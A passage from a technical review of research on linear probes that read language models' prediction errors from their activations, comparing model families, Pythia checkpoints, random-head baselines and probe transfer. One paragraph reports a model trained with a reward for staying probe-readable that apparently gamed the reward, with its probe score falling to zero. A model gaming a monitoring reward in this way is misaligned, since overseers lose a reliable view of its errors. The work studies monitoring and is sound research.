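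Model size alone predicts little about a probe's score. GPT-2's scores barely change over a twelvefold range of sizes, and Qwen's stay within 0.07 of each other over a 64-fold range. Qwen's scores do fall in the middle of that range, from 0.275 at 1.5B to 0.214 at 14B. The 14B figure is less reliable than it looks because it averages seven fits, four of which scored about 0.185 and three about 0.251. The fits may have converged on two different directions, but Carmichael did not keep the data that would show this. The four lower-scoring probes would fall below his threshold of 0.21 for a healthy model.

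In the first version of the study, Carmichael made a stronger claim about size, concluding that larger models discard more information about their errors on the way to the output. The output-controlled residual in GPT-2 had risen from 0.099 in the smallest model to 0.103, 0.164 and 0.174 in the largest. The revised version puts the smallest model at 0.140, above the original 0.103 for the next size up, so the original numbers no longer support a steady rise.

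A second detail counts against the original claim. When Carmichael made the last-layer predictor wider in the larger models, the residual in the largest grew from 0.174 to 0.211. A wider predictor should leave a smaller residual, so the wider one probably fitted the losses less well.

### Instruction-tuned models

Most people use instruction-tuned models, so a method that worked only on base models would have limited value. Carmichael refitted the probe in both versions of seven models:

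| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.215 | 0.312 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.275 | 0.266 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.265 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.291 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.214 | 0.237 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.339 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.285 |

The score changed by less than 0.04 in six of the seven pairs and never fell by more than 0.01. In the seventh, Qwen 0.5B, it rose by 0.097. Its base score had also kept rising with the token budget, so the gain may partly reflect a difference in how much text the probe needs in each version.

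The probe could already read the signal in all seven base models, so the comparison shows that instruction tuning usually preserves a signal, but not whether it could restore one in a collapsed model such as Llama 3.1 8B. The scores also measure how well the probe predicts losses on Wikipedia text, which the tuned models rarely have to continue in normal use.

### The drop within Llama

The score falls from 0.286 in Llama 3.2 1B to 0.091 in the 3B model. A poor choice of layer can't explain this, because no layer in the 3B or 8B model scores above 0.12. A more flexible probe helps only a little. At the last layer of the 3B model, a small neural network scored 0.147 on test text, against 0.104 for a linear probe. When Carmichael replaced the linear control for confidence and norm with a nonlinear one, the 3B model's score fell to −0.005, so even the weak signal that the linear probe found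 there may have been a nonlinear function of confidence and norm.

The two models differ in more than size. The 1B model has 16 layers, 32 attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) and a width of 2,048. The 3B model has 28 layers, 24 heads and a width of 3,072. Meta made both by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B (pruning) and then training them further using larger models' predictions. The readable 1B model was therefore made from a collapsed one. Pruning and retraining can apparently restore the signal, though they didn't in the 3B model.

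Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers, 32 heads and a width of 4,096, but score 0.093 and 0.313, so their overall shape can't account for the gap. Their training data differ, but so do their tokenisers and training procedures, and Mistral's developers have not published what the model was trained on. The tokeniser matters because it determines which losses the probe has to predict, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Llama 3.2 1B uses the same tokeniser as Llama 3.1 8B and scores 0.286.

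Carmichael looked for a mechanism by replacing the output of one block at a time with its average over the data. Doing this to the layer 1 feed-forward block lowered the probe's score in Llama 1B and Mistral 7B but raised it in Llama 3B. Replacing the output of early blocks also raised the loss by more than 3.5, which multiplies the perplexity by over 30. A probe's score in a model this damaged is weak evidence of how the intact model works, so Carmichael reports only the direction of the change.

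### Pythia as the controlled case

Comparisons between model families can't separate the effects of architecture and data, because the developers changed both. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a controlled experiment. The team trained models of eight sizes on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and used the same tokeniser, optimiser and order of text for every model. They also trained a second copy of each model on a version of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed, and Carmichael tested one of these copies.

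| Pythia model | Layers | Heads | Width | ρ_partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.301 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.105 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.106 |
| 1.4B, deduplicated Pile | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.100 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.238 |

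The three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads score between 0.100 and 0.106, and the other six score between 0.208 and 0.382. The three largest models have more layers and more heads but still score above 0.20, so readability doesn't simply fall as either increases. A neural-network probe raised the 1.4B model's test score from 0.129 to 0.172, which is above the detection floor but below the healthy range, so "collapse" refers to what a linear probe can read.

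The suite holds most of the training recipe constant, but the peak learning rate falls from 0.001 in the 70M model to 0.00012 in the two largest. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. It can't be the sole cause of the collapse, because the 410M and 1B models had the same peak rate and only the 410M model collapsed.

The first version of Carmichael's study also lists batch size, the amount of text per training step, among the things that varied with model size. That was true only of a preliminary release of Pythia, in which the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models had batches of 4 million tokens. Biderman and colleagues then retrained every model in the suite with batches of about 2 million tokens and replaced the originals. If batch size still differed, it might explain the collapse at two model sizes, since both are among those three, although the third has the highest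 score in the suite.

Much of the case against model size as the cause depends on Pythia 1B. Without it, the two low-scoring sizes would be neighbours, and a dip between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters would fit the data as well as the layer and head counts do. But the 1B model is unusual. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) leaves it out of all comparisons between sizes. It is also the only Pythia model trained in bfloat16, a number format with a wider range but less precision than the half-precision format used for the others. Its developers switched formats after a sudden jump in the loss.

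The number format can't explain the collapse, because the other five readable sizes used the same half-precision arithmetic as the collapsed ones. But it could have affected the score of the one model that separates the effect of size from that of shape. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much the format affected their results, and nobody seems to have measured its effect on probes.

### How the score changes during training

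The Pythia developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model. Carmichael fitted new probes at ten checkpoints of the 1B and 1.4B models, which have the same width. Nine of those checkpoints are listed below.

| Training step | 1B perplexity | 1B ρ_partial | 1.4B perplexity | 1.4B ρ_partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,424.9 | 0.315 | 1,660.9 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 139.4 | 0.303 | 136.3 | 0.314 |
| 4,000 | 41.0 | 0.226 | 40.3 | 0.254 |
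| 8,000 | 32.3 | 0.242 | 30.4 | 0.156 |
| 16,000 | 27.8 | 0.134 | 25.4 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 25.1 | 0.252 | 22.5 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 22.9 | 0.257 | 20.6 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 20.4 | 0.206 | 18.4 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 (end) | 20.6 | 0.246 | 18.4 | 0.106 |

Both models start with a readable signal, which falls below the detection floor at step 16,000. In the 1B model, the signal recovers by step 32,000. In the 1.4B model, it stays low until at least step 32,000, returns to 0.214 at step 64,000 and then falls again. Carmichael concludes that both architectures can represent the signal, but that training preserves it in the 1B model and erases it in the 1.4B model.

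"Erases" suggests a one-way process, but the 1.4B model's score returned to 0.214. By Carmichael's thresholds, the 1.4B model was healthy at step 64,000 and the 1B model was below the detection floor at step 16,000, so the classification depends on which checkpoint is tested. The 1B model's score still rose by 0.040 over the last 15,000 steps, when the learning rate was already close to its minimum. If training had ended earlier or later, the gap between the two final models might have been much smaller or larger.

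The gap between the models' scores at equal perplexity varies. The 1.4B model at step 64,000 and the finished 1B model both have a perplexity of 20.6, and they score 0.214 and 0.246. At a perplexity of about 25, the 1.4B model scores 0.123 and the 1B model 0.252. The 1.4B model's higher score at step 64,000 could be a brief exception or part of a long recovery. Carmichael took no measurements between steps 64,000 and 128,000, where 63 more checkpoints are available. Wang and colleagues found that a regular pattern in the updates to the 1.4B model's attention weights nearly vanished between steps 96,000 and 118,000 and then came back. No evidence yet connects this change to the probe scores, but it is a good reason to measure them at those steps.

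It is also unclear whether the early signal is the one that later disappears. At step 256, the models' perplexity is above 1,400, so they can predict very little, and much of what they have learned is probably how common each word is. A probe could then score well by recognising contexts that tend to come before rare words, even though the models don't yet use that information in their own predictions. If the models learn to use it later in training, their confidence would reflect it and the partial correlation would fall.

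On that reading, a falling score could mean the model has improved, since its confidence would reflect errors that only a probe could detect before. Measuring how well confidence alone predicts loss at each checkpoint could test this. Confidence should become a better predictor as the probe's score falls if the information has moved into the output, but not if the information has been lost.

### Whether the training text matters

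The study makes only one controlled change of pretraining corpus, replacing the Pile with its deduplicated version. This changed the 1.4B model's score from 0.106 to 0.100, which is within the variation between fits. Removing near-duplicates shrank the Pile to 207 billion tokens, so Biderman and colleagues trained on it for about one and a half passes to reach the same 300 billion tokens.

This is a small change, because both versions of the corpus contain the same kinds of text. The comparison also covers only a collapsed model, whose score was already low and had little room to fall, so it doesn't show that a readable model would stay readable on another corpus. It is mainly useful because it adds a second training run of the same architecture, which makes it less likely that the 1.4B model collapsed by chance.

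The uncontrolled comparisons suggest that quite different corpora can produce a readable signal. GPT-2's training data was web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Phi-3 Mini's was heavily filtered web text and text generated by other models, yet both score about 0.30. But neither these comparisons nor the one between Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B can isolate the effect of the corpus. A proper test would train one architecture on two very different corpora, such as web pages and books, with everything else the same.

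### How far the causal claim holds

Carmichael's title attributes readability to architecture. According to the release note for the early draft *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, he previously called the study "Architecture Predicts Linear Readability of Decision Quality in Transformers". The older title is closer to what the evidence supports.

The most direct counterexample is in Carmichael's own results. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, 16 heads and a width of 1,024, the same as Pythia 410M. It scores in GPT-2's range of 0.29 to 0.30, while Pythia 410M scores 0.105. The two models differ in some design details, such as how they encode token positions, but 24 layers and 16 heads are clearly not enough to cause a collapse. Carmichael accepts that no configuration he tested collapses under every training recipe, and limits the causal claim to comparisons within one recipe.

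Even within Pythia, the claim has little statistical support. Carmichael compares the two collapsed sizes with every other pair that can be drawn from the eight sizes. Of the 28 possible pairs, the collapsed pair has the largest gap in average score from the other six sizes, so p = 1/28, or 0.036, the smallest value possible with 28 pairs. This result was guaranteed, because he identified the pair after seeing the scores, and the two lowest scores always produce the largest gap.

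A fairer test is to calculate the probability that the two lowest-scoring sizes would have the same numbers of layers and heads by chance. Two of the 28 possible pairs do (410M with 1.4B, and 2.8B with 6.9B), so the probability is 2/28, or about 0.07. If a shared head count or a shared width alone would also have seemed meaningful, four pairs qualify and the probability is 0.14. Carmichael obtains p = 0.012 by adding the deduplicated 1.4B model as a ninth data point, but that model has the same architecture as the original, so it can't count as a separate data point.

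Carmichael's test for differences between families has also become weaker. In the first version, family membership explained 92% of the variation in scores (p = 0.006). In the revised version, it explains 56.8% (p = 0.053). The original analysis can't have included all three Llama models, because the gap between scores of 0.286 and 0.09 within that family would have kept the share well below 92%. Including all three gives a share close to the revised figure, so the earlier result seems to have depended on leaving out the Llama model that didn't fit. His code documentation also lists p = 0.003 for a set of 14 models, so either the result is very sensitive to the choice of models or one of the figures is out of date. Families differ in data, training and architecture, so even a clear family effect wouldn't show which of these caused it.

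One of Carmichael's experiments shows that training can remove the signal without a change in architecture. He trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B with an extra reward for keeping decision quality linearly readable at one layer. The score fell from 0.126 to about zero, while perplexity improved. The starting score was low because he used a small token budget, so the fall is smaller than it would have been from 0.215. Still, the reward had the opposite of its intended effect, and Carmichael suspects that the model learned to earn it without preserving the direction his probe reads.

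He acknowledges the main gap in the Pythia evidence. No other size in the suite has 24 layers or 16 heads, so he can't tell from the data whether depth, head count or the combination matters. He proposes training new models that change one of these at a time. He says a gradual change in score would count against his claim of a sudden collapse, as would a model with 24 layers and 16 heads that stayed readable after a change in training settings.

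At a width of 2,048, the 1B and 1.4B models already provide two of the four combinations needed. The missing ones are 24 layers with 8 heads and 16 layers with 16 heads. Changing the number of heads at a fixed width doesn't change the number of parameters, so the two new models should take about as long to train as the old ones. Biderman and colleagues report 4,830 hours on A100 graphics processors for the 1B model and 7,120 for the 1.4B model, or about 12,000 hours in total. That much computing is expensive for an independent researcher but not for a large laboratory. Repeating the 1B run in half precision would also remove the doubt about its number format.

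Some useful tests need no new training. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, up to 410M. If all ten 410M models scored about 0.10, the collapse would be a reliable result of that architecture and training recipe. If they ranged from 0.10 to 0.30, much of the pattern in Pythia could be due to chance. The deduplicated versions of the other sizes would provide a second run of each readable model, and the preliminary Pythia release another set with slightly different training settings.

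Nobody seems to have independently replicated the study or tested the procedure on newer open-weight models. The most recent family in the study is Gemma 3, which Google released in March 2025. Carmichael's public code can run the full procedure on any language model from the Hugging Face repository, so anyone who plans to rely on a refitted probe can measure their model's readability directly, which is safer than inferring it from the model's size, family or number of layers.

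## How activation geometry can produce a high score without readable decision quality

In the first version of Carmichael's study, the highest partial correlation was 0.388, for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. But a random head (an untrained probe with random weights) scored 0.213 on the same activations. His healthy range starts at 0.21, so even the untrained probe would have passed the test.

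The revised version reports 0.216 for the fitted probe and −0.004 for a random head. This moves Gemma 3 1B from the top of the ranking to the bottom edge of the healthy range.

### Whether the model or the layer is the cause

The odd result probably came from the layer at which the first version read Gemma's activations. That version read them at layer 1, counting from 0, and the revised version reads them at layer 11. The first version also fitted this probe on 150 tokens per unit of width instead of the standard 350, and the fitted probe's two scores don't show which difference mattered. However, the random head's score fell from 0.213 to almost zero between versions, and the amount of training text can't have caused that because a random head isn't trained.

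Carmichael first described the anomaly as specific to the 1B model. In the new figures, the anomaly appears narrower than that, and it doesn't seem to be a general feature of early layers either. The random-head scores for the last three models below come from the first version.

| Model | Layer | Fitted probe | Random head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, first version | 1 | 0.388 | 0.213 |
| Gemma 3 1B, revised | 11 | 0.216 | −0.004 |
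| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 0.191 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0.091 | −0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.093 | 0.005 |

Carmichael's other checks cannot show whether the probe needed fitting, although they made the layer 1 result look strong. The scores had a standard deviation of only 0.004 across seeds. The output-controlled residual was 0.307, far above that of any other model. Controlling for confidence and norm removed only 21% of the raw correlation, compared with 49% to 76% in the other models.

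The one sign of trouble is that the first version gives a linear probe at layer 1 a score of only 0.266 on test text, 0.122 below its validation score. The largest such fall Carmichael reports for another model is 0.039.

A probe fitted on C4 also worked at layer 1, with a score of 0.457, and the WikiText probe did nearly as well there. Both results make sense if random weights already score fairly well at that layer, because even poor labels would then give a usable probe. A random head doesn't depend on any training text, so it can score well on every corpus where the same geometry is present. Good transfer therefore doesn't rule out that the geometry produces the score, so a transfer test also needs to score random heads on the new text.

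Choosing the layer with the highest score makes the problem more likely, because it favours layers where the geometry raises all scores. One could instead choose the layer where the fitted probe outscores random heads by the widest margin.

### How a random head can score well

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. It is an illustration, not a measurement of Gemma's activations.

Suppose that the activations at some layer have a total variance of 1. A share s of it lies along a single direction, u, and the rest is spread evenly over hundreds of other directions. A random head gives every direction a weight drawn from the standard normal distribution. If its weight on u is z, then u contributes z²s to the variance of the head's score. The other weights are sometimes large and sometimes small, but there are so many of them that together they contribute about 1 − s. The squared correlation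 between the head's score and the activation along u is therefore

r² = z²s / (z²s + 1 − s).

With s = 0.9 and z = 1, the squared correlation is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, so the correlation is 0.95. With s = 0.01 and z = 1, the squared correlation is 0.01, so the correlation is 0.10. The value of z varies between heads, but when s is 0.9, about half of random heads have an absolute correlation with u of roughly 0.9 or more.

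Now suppose that u has a partial correlation of 0.25 with the loss and that the other directions are unrelated to it. The random head's correlation with the loss is then about 0.95 × 0.25, or 0.24, when s is 0.9, and about 0.025 when s is 0.01. The best possible fitted probe would score 0.25 in both cases, so fitting makes much difference only when s is 0.01.

The weight z is negative as often as it is positive, so half of the heads in the first case would score around −0.24. The average over many heads would then be about zero, and a reader would wrongly conclude that individual random heads score near zero. Fitting sets the sign of a probe, so the scores of fitted probes don't cancel in this way. A fair comparison uses the absolute scores of many random heads and preferably reports their spread as well as their average. If 5% of random heads score above 0.30 in absolute value, a fitted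 probe's score of 0.31 is unimpressive.

In the first version of the study, the random-head scores of ten models other than Gemma 3 1B ranged from −0.055 to 0.023. Their average was −0.006, but their average absolute value was 0.019. Both are small compared with most of the fitted scores.

The random head in Pythia 70M did better, scoring 0.078, about a quarter of the fitted probe's 0.301. If the variance were equal in all 512 directions, a head with z = 1 would have a correlation of 0.044 with the best direction and score about 0.013. Reaching 0.078 would take a z of about 6, which practically never happens, so some directions in that model must carry much more variance than others.

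The same reasoning applies to the −0.004 at Gemma's layer 11. If that layer had a direction with 90% of the variance and a partial correlation of 0.25 with the loss, only about 0.4% of random heads would score so close to zero. A score of −0.004 from a single head is therefore fairly good evidence against an effect of that size, but an average over several heads would be much weaker evidence because positive and negative scores could cancel.

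Carmichael's control for the activation norm should remove part of the effect, but how much depends on the values along u. If these run from 10 to 30, the norm rises with them and the control works. If they run from −20 to 20, the norm is about the same at both ends, so the control does not remove the difference between them.

The random head's 0.213 correlation with the loss is still real, and one could even use the head as a monitor. But it doesn't support the claim that the model has a special direction for its own errors. A dominant direction at such an early layer might, for example, separate punctuation from words, and the tokens that follow punctuation might be harder to predict than the model's confidence suggests. This is a guess, but listing the tokens with the highest and lowest values along the main direction would be an easy way to check it. If the guess is right, the probe should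 do well on texts with similar punctuation and badly on others.

### The low-variance direction in GPT-2

The probe in GPT-2 124M appears to rely on a very different kind of signal. Its weights are almost perpendicular to the direction of greatest variance (cosine 0.002), and the ten directions with the most variance together make up only 3.7% of the probe's direction.

A small cosine doesn't rule out the problem, though, because the effect of a direction on the scores also depends on its variance. In 768 dimensions, a random head typically has a cosine of only about 1/√768, or 0.036, with any given direction. As the calculation above shows, the head's scores can still follow that direction almost perfectly if it has most of the variance.

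The result holds up for GPT-2, where the probe's cosine of 0.002 with the main direction is equivalent to a z of about 0.055. Even if that direction had 90% of the activation variance, it would account for only about 3% of the variance in the probe's score, assuming the other weights fall on directions of average variance. The probe's 0.289 therefore can't come mainly from the main direction.

If the signal lies in directions with little variance, methods that compress activations may lose it. Reducing GPT-2's activations to their ten main directions would discard almost everything the probe reads. Carmichael gives a similar explanation for why sparse-autoencoder features gave a weaker result than raw activations (0.255 against 0.290 in the first version). A sparse autoencoder is trained to minimize the squared error of its reconstruction, and leaving out a direction with 0.1% of the variance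 barely increases that error.

Overfitting is a simpler explanation for at least part of that gap. With 24,576 features, GPT-2's standard budget gives the probe only 11 tokens per weight instead of 350. The least-squares estimate applied earlier to C4 would predict a fall from 0.29 to about 0.21 from overfitting alone. The actual fall was smaller, perhaps because only a few of the features are active at a time. Fitting the same probe on several million tokens would show whether the features have lost the signal.

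### Fitted probes on untrained networks

A random head on a trained network tests whether a probe needs fitting. The reverse test fits a probe to a network that still has its random starting weights. If that probe scores well, the information was easy to extract before the network had learned anything.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that such probes should often work. A wide network with random weights computes many different nonlinear functions of its input. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these functions, and with enough of them, a weighted sum can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. A high probe score may therefore mean only that the network has many features.

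One simulation drew random points from a square, passed their two coordinates through 256 random cosine functions, and fed the results into a small neural network. A linear probe was then fitted to recover the coordinates from the network's output features. Once the network had about 100 features, the probe explained nearly all the variance in the coordinates even when the network was untrained, so the probe's score no longer distinguished an untrained network from a trained one.

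To separate the two, Kutluozen and colleagues also measured what they call reverse predictivity, the share of variance in the features that the coordinates could explain. With 1,024 features, it was about 0.2 in the untrained network, 0.78 in a trained one, and 0.99 in one trained with strong weight decay, which penalises large weights. Both trained networks had a perfect score on the ordinary probe. The untrained network had kept the coordinates, but most of its variance came from nonlinear functions of them that the probe did not use.

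They also tested probes on data outside the training distribution, which is the most relevant test for transfer. Probes on untrained networks did worse there than probes on trained networks at small and moderate widths, but nearly as well at large widths. So a probe on a wide enough network can transfer well even if the network hasn't learned a direction for what the probe reads.

This work concerns simulated data and vision models. In six pretrained vision transformers, Kutluozen and colleagues found more structure than in a random network, but much less than they would have found if the factors they tested had dominated the activations. Decision quality is also a harder target than a position in a square, because the loss depends on a token that the model hasn't seen yet. It may be much harder to read from a random network's activations.

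Reverse predictivity would be a misleading test for a quality probe. For a single quantity, it can't exceed the share of variance along the main direction, so anything a model encodes in a low-variance direction scores near zero. In the illustration above, the loss would explain 5.6% of the activations' variance (0.25² × 0.9) when u has 90% of it, but only 0.06% when u has 1%. Reverse predictivity is therefore about 90 times higher in the case where a random head does nearly as well as a fitted probe. It measures whether a factor dominates a network's activations, which a monitor doesn't require. It matters more whether fitting finds something that random weights miss.

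A probe can also read information from an untrained language model, at least for a crude target. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B, a model with public training checkpoints, a list of nine sentences. They added the same vector to the activations at each token of one sentence. They then used a linear probe on the last token of the prompt to identify the altered sentence, which a random guess would get right 11.1% of the time.

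When the added vector was four times as long as a typical activation vector, the probe was right 37.2% of the time on the untrained network, compared with 11.3% for a probe fitted on shuffled labels. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, though the model's own answers to the same question were still at chance. The random network explains why the probe does better than guessing before training, but not why it is nearly perfect after it.

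Rubin and colleagues repeated the test in three networks with random weights, without asking them anything, using a vector eight times the typical length. The probe found the altered sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% after another 256 tokens. In control runs with no added vector, the rates were 11.5% and 10.9%. Attention with random weights evidently passes on some trace of a large disturbance, even over a long stretch of text.

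The same control scored above chance in the pretrained network, and Rubin and colleagues couldn't explain why. They therefore drew no conclusion about how training had changed the trace, although the probe's accuracy alone might have suggested one. Their frozen probes were also sensitive to changes in the list's text and numbering.

A disturbance this large is much easier to detect than an ordinary prediction error, so these percentages don't indicate how well a quality probe would do in an untrained network. One could easily run the same control by passing WikiText through a randomly initialised copy of GPT-2 124M and fitting a quality probe to its activations. The labels, losses, and confidence and norm controls should all come from the trained model. The untrained model's own losses would be no use, because it gives all tokens nearly the same probability.

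If this probe scored close to 0.19, the figure for the first layer of the trained model, that part of the signal would probably reflect which texts are hard to predict rather than anything the model had learned about its errors. A score near zero would considerably strengthen Carmichael's case. The test should also include the new text or task, since a probe might transfer only because the same simple text features predict errors in both places.

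### Geometry scores that use no labels

Some measures describe the shape of a model's activations without any losses or graded answers. They take little work to compute, which makes them attractive for comparing models. One is the participation ratio, which Kutluozen and colleagues report alongside their tests:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one of the activations' principal directions. The ratio is 768 if all 768 directions have equal variance and 1 if one direction has all the variance.

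The effective rank has the same two extremes but is based on entropy. It equals exp(−Σ p ln p), where the values p are a matrix's singular values divided by their sum. RankMe, a score designed for comparing pretrained image models without labelled data, applies this formula to a matrix with one row of activations per input. If the activations are centred, the singular values of that matrix are proportional to the square roots of the variances.

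The square root makes a large difference when one direction dominates. If the activations have width 768, with 90% of the variance along one direction and the rest spread evenly, the participation ratio is 1.2. The entropy formula gives 2.7 when applied to the variances, but 552 when applied to their square roots, as in RankMe. The main direction has about 6,900 times the variance of any other, but its singular value is only 83 times as large, and the other 767 singular values add up to more than that. Judging by RankMe, the activations would seem well spread out, even though a typical random head would follow a single direction almost exactly. The participation ratio, or the largest direction's share of the variance, is a better warning of the kind of problem seen in Gemma.

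Even a good warning doesn't show whether a model's errors are readable. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, two directions accounted for 99.6% of the variance in the network trained with weight decay, which gives a participation ratio of about 2. In the untrained network, the top two directions accounted for 25%, which puts the ratio between 8 and 31. A linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from both networks.

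A geometry score that tracked benchmark performance would not solve this either, since it would rank Pythia 1.4B above the more readable Pythia 1B.

These scores also can't identify individual errors, because each one is a single number for a whole set of activations, whether the model predicted their tokens well or badly. Shuffling the losses among the tokens would leave the effective rank unchanged, but it would destroy the relation between activations and losses that a quality probe is supposed to read.

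Other geometric measures, such as the length of a token's activation vector or its distance from the average activation, do give each token its own value. These could rank tokens by risk without any fitting, but the simple statistics Carmichael tried did not predict his labels.

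## Carrying a fitted probe into a later checkpoint or a different model

The geometry of a model's activations also limits where a fitted probe can be reused. Checkpoints from one training run have related activation spaces, so researchers can try the probe's existing weights directly in a new checkpoint. To move a probe between models from different families, they first need a map from one model's activations to the other's. In both cases the aim is to avoid labelling data again, which matters most when the labels come from graded answers.

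### Later checkpoints of the same model

In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) reused probes during the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with public checkpoints, to track benchmark performance without generating answers at every checkpoint. At seven checkpoints, 200,000 training steps apart, they sampled eight answers to each question from six benchmarks of knowledge, maths, reasoning and code. They fitted probes to predict the share of correct answers from the model's activations on the question alone, and tested each probe on all later checkpoints. To compute the AUROC, they counted a question as positive if at least half of its answers were correct.

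Both probes are nonlinear. One is a small transformer that takes in the model's activations layer by layer, and the other adds trainable adapters to the model's own weight matrices. At step 800,000, the small transformer had an average AUROC of 0.789 and the adapters 0.676, compared with 0.581 for a linear baseline that averaged the predictions of a separate regression at every layer. Including the weak early layers may explain part of the baseline's low score, since linear probes at a single well-chosen layer have done better elsewhere. The transfer results cover only the two nonlinear probes, so they don't show how well a linear probe would work on later checkpoints.

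The table shows how much AUROC a probe loses compared with one fitted on the test checkpoint itself. Each figure is an average over all pairs of numbered checkpoints the same distance apart, calculated from Liu and colleagues' results.

| Steps between checkpoints | Small transformer | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.007 | 0.034 |
| 400,000 | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| 600,000 | 0.010 | 0.055 |
| 800,000 | 0.014 | 0.065 |
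| 1,000,000 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| 1,200,000 | 0.030 | 0.091 |

The small transformer from step 200,000 still scored 0.741 at step 1.4 million, where a new one scored 0.771. The adapters from step 200,000 fell to 0.583, against 0.674 for new ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that adapters become outdated because they correct particular weight matrices, which change faster during training than the activations do.

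Results on individual benchmarks varied more than the average. On MBPP, a set of Python tasks, the small transformer probe fitted at step 200,000 scored 0.676 on the final checkpoint, while the one fitted at step 1.4 million scored 0.738. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the step-200,000 probe showed no drop in score. HumanEval, a coding benchmark, had only 64 test problems, and scores ranged from 0.797 to 0.925 even for probes tested on their own checkpoint.

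Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the relation between activations and correctness is an "invariant property" of the architecture, whatever the weights. The first layer of their probe, a small transformer, reads the embeddings of the question's words, so the probe could learn from the wording alone which questions are hard. It would then transfer well because the questions stay the same. Deeper layers did seem to help, as the AUROC rose from 0.701 with the first 8 layers to 0.773 with 16 and 0.789 with all 32, but the probes with more input layers were also larger networks. Fitting a transformer of the same size on the question text alone would show how much the activations contribute.

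AUROC also doesn't show whether a probe tracks a model's improvement during training, because it compares questions within one checkpoint. A probe that gave each question the same score at every checkpoint could rank the questions well and still miss the improvement. To track it, the probe's average prediction has to rise with the real benchmark score. Fitting the probe took 8.4 hours, including the grading, and each later evaluation took 0.05 hours instead of 0.78, so the method saves time only if the probe keeps tracking the score for about a dozen checkpoints or more without refitting.

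Very early checkpoints carry an extra risk. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied the unembedding matrix, which turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token. After 1,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia 1B scored the wrong verb, "is", above "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". When they decoded the same activations with the final checkpoint's matrix, "are" scored higher. The same activations can therefore give a different loss and confidence at another checkpoint, and a quality probe's label depends on both. In Pythia, the main reorganisation happened in the first 0.4% to 1.1% of training, long before the stage that Liu and colleagues tested.

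Nobody seems to have carried a token-loss probe from one checkpoint to another. Carmichael's ten checkpoints of Pythia 1B and 1.4B would be good ones to try first, because the test could also show whether the signal that is readable at step 256 is the one that later fades.

### From a base model to its post-trained version

Most users only use a base model after post-training has turned it into an assistant. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, fitted linear probes in six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and applied them to the post-trained versions, and also did the reverse. The main task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock rescaled each checkpoint's activations by their own mean and spread, which requires no labels, so only the probe's direction had to transfer.

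The results use d′, a measure of how well a score separates two classes:

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A d′ of 0 corresponds to guessing, 1 to an AUROC of 0.76, and 2 to an AUROC of 0.92.

Probes that read the average activation over the text's own tokens lost at most 0.15 in d′ at any depth, averaged over the models. Probes that read the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, lost 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the layers. For a probe that starts at a d′ of 2.5, a loss of 1.5 lowers the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.76.

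The good result on the text's tokens is partly a ceiling effect. On summaries of textbook chapters, 89% of the scores were at the maximum possible with so few texts, so a somewhat worse probe could have scored just as well. Short chat messages are a better test because they were harder to classify, and the largest loss on them in any model was 0.16. Changing the text reduced performance far more than this change of checkpoint. In Gemma 3, a probe fitted on newspaper articles ranked the chat messages in the wrong order within the same model, with a median d′ of −0.46.

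A moved direction explains only part of the last-token losses. In four of the six families, a new probe fitted on the post-trained model also did worse on at least one set of texts than one fitted on the base model. No map could have recovered that lost signal for a linear probe.

This suggests that correctness probes that read the end of a question will transfer poorly, because post-training changes the activations most there. It is harder to predict how well token-loss probes will transfer, because every position in a Wikipedia article is both part of the text and a place where the model forms its next prediction. Laubrock's labels also describe the text, so they stay the same after post-training, while the model's losses change. Carmichael's seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models would allow a direct test, since the two models in each pair have the same width and the base model's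 probe can be applied to the instruction-tuned model without a map.

### Rotating a probe into another model

Between families, a common method is to estimate a rotation. Alpman and Altun ran 600 unlabelled sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, through a source model, which already had a probe, and a target model, which needed one. They kept the activation at the last token, 60% of the way up each model, and subtracted each model's average. This gives a pair of vectors for every sentence, aᵢ in the source and bᵢ in the target. The orthogonal Procrustes method then finds the matrix R that minimises

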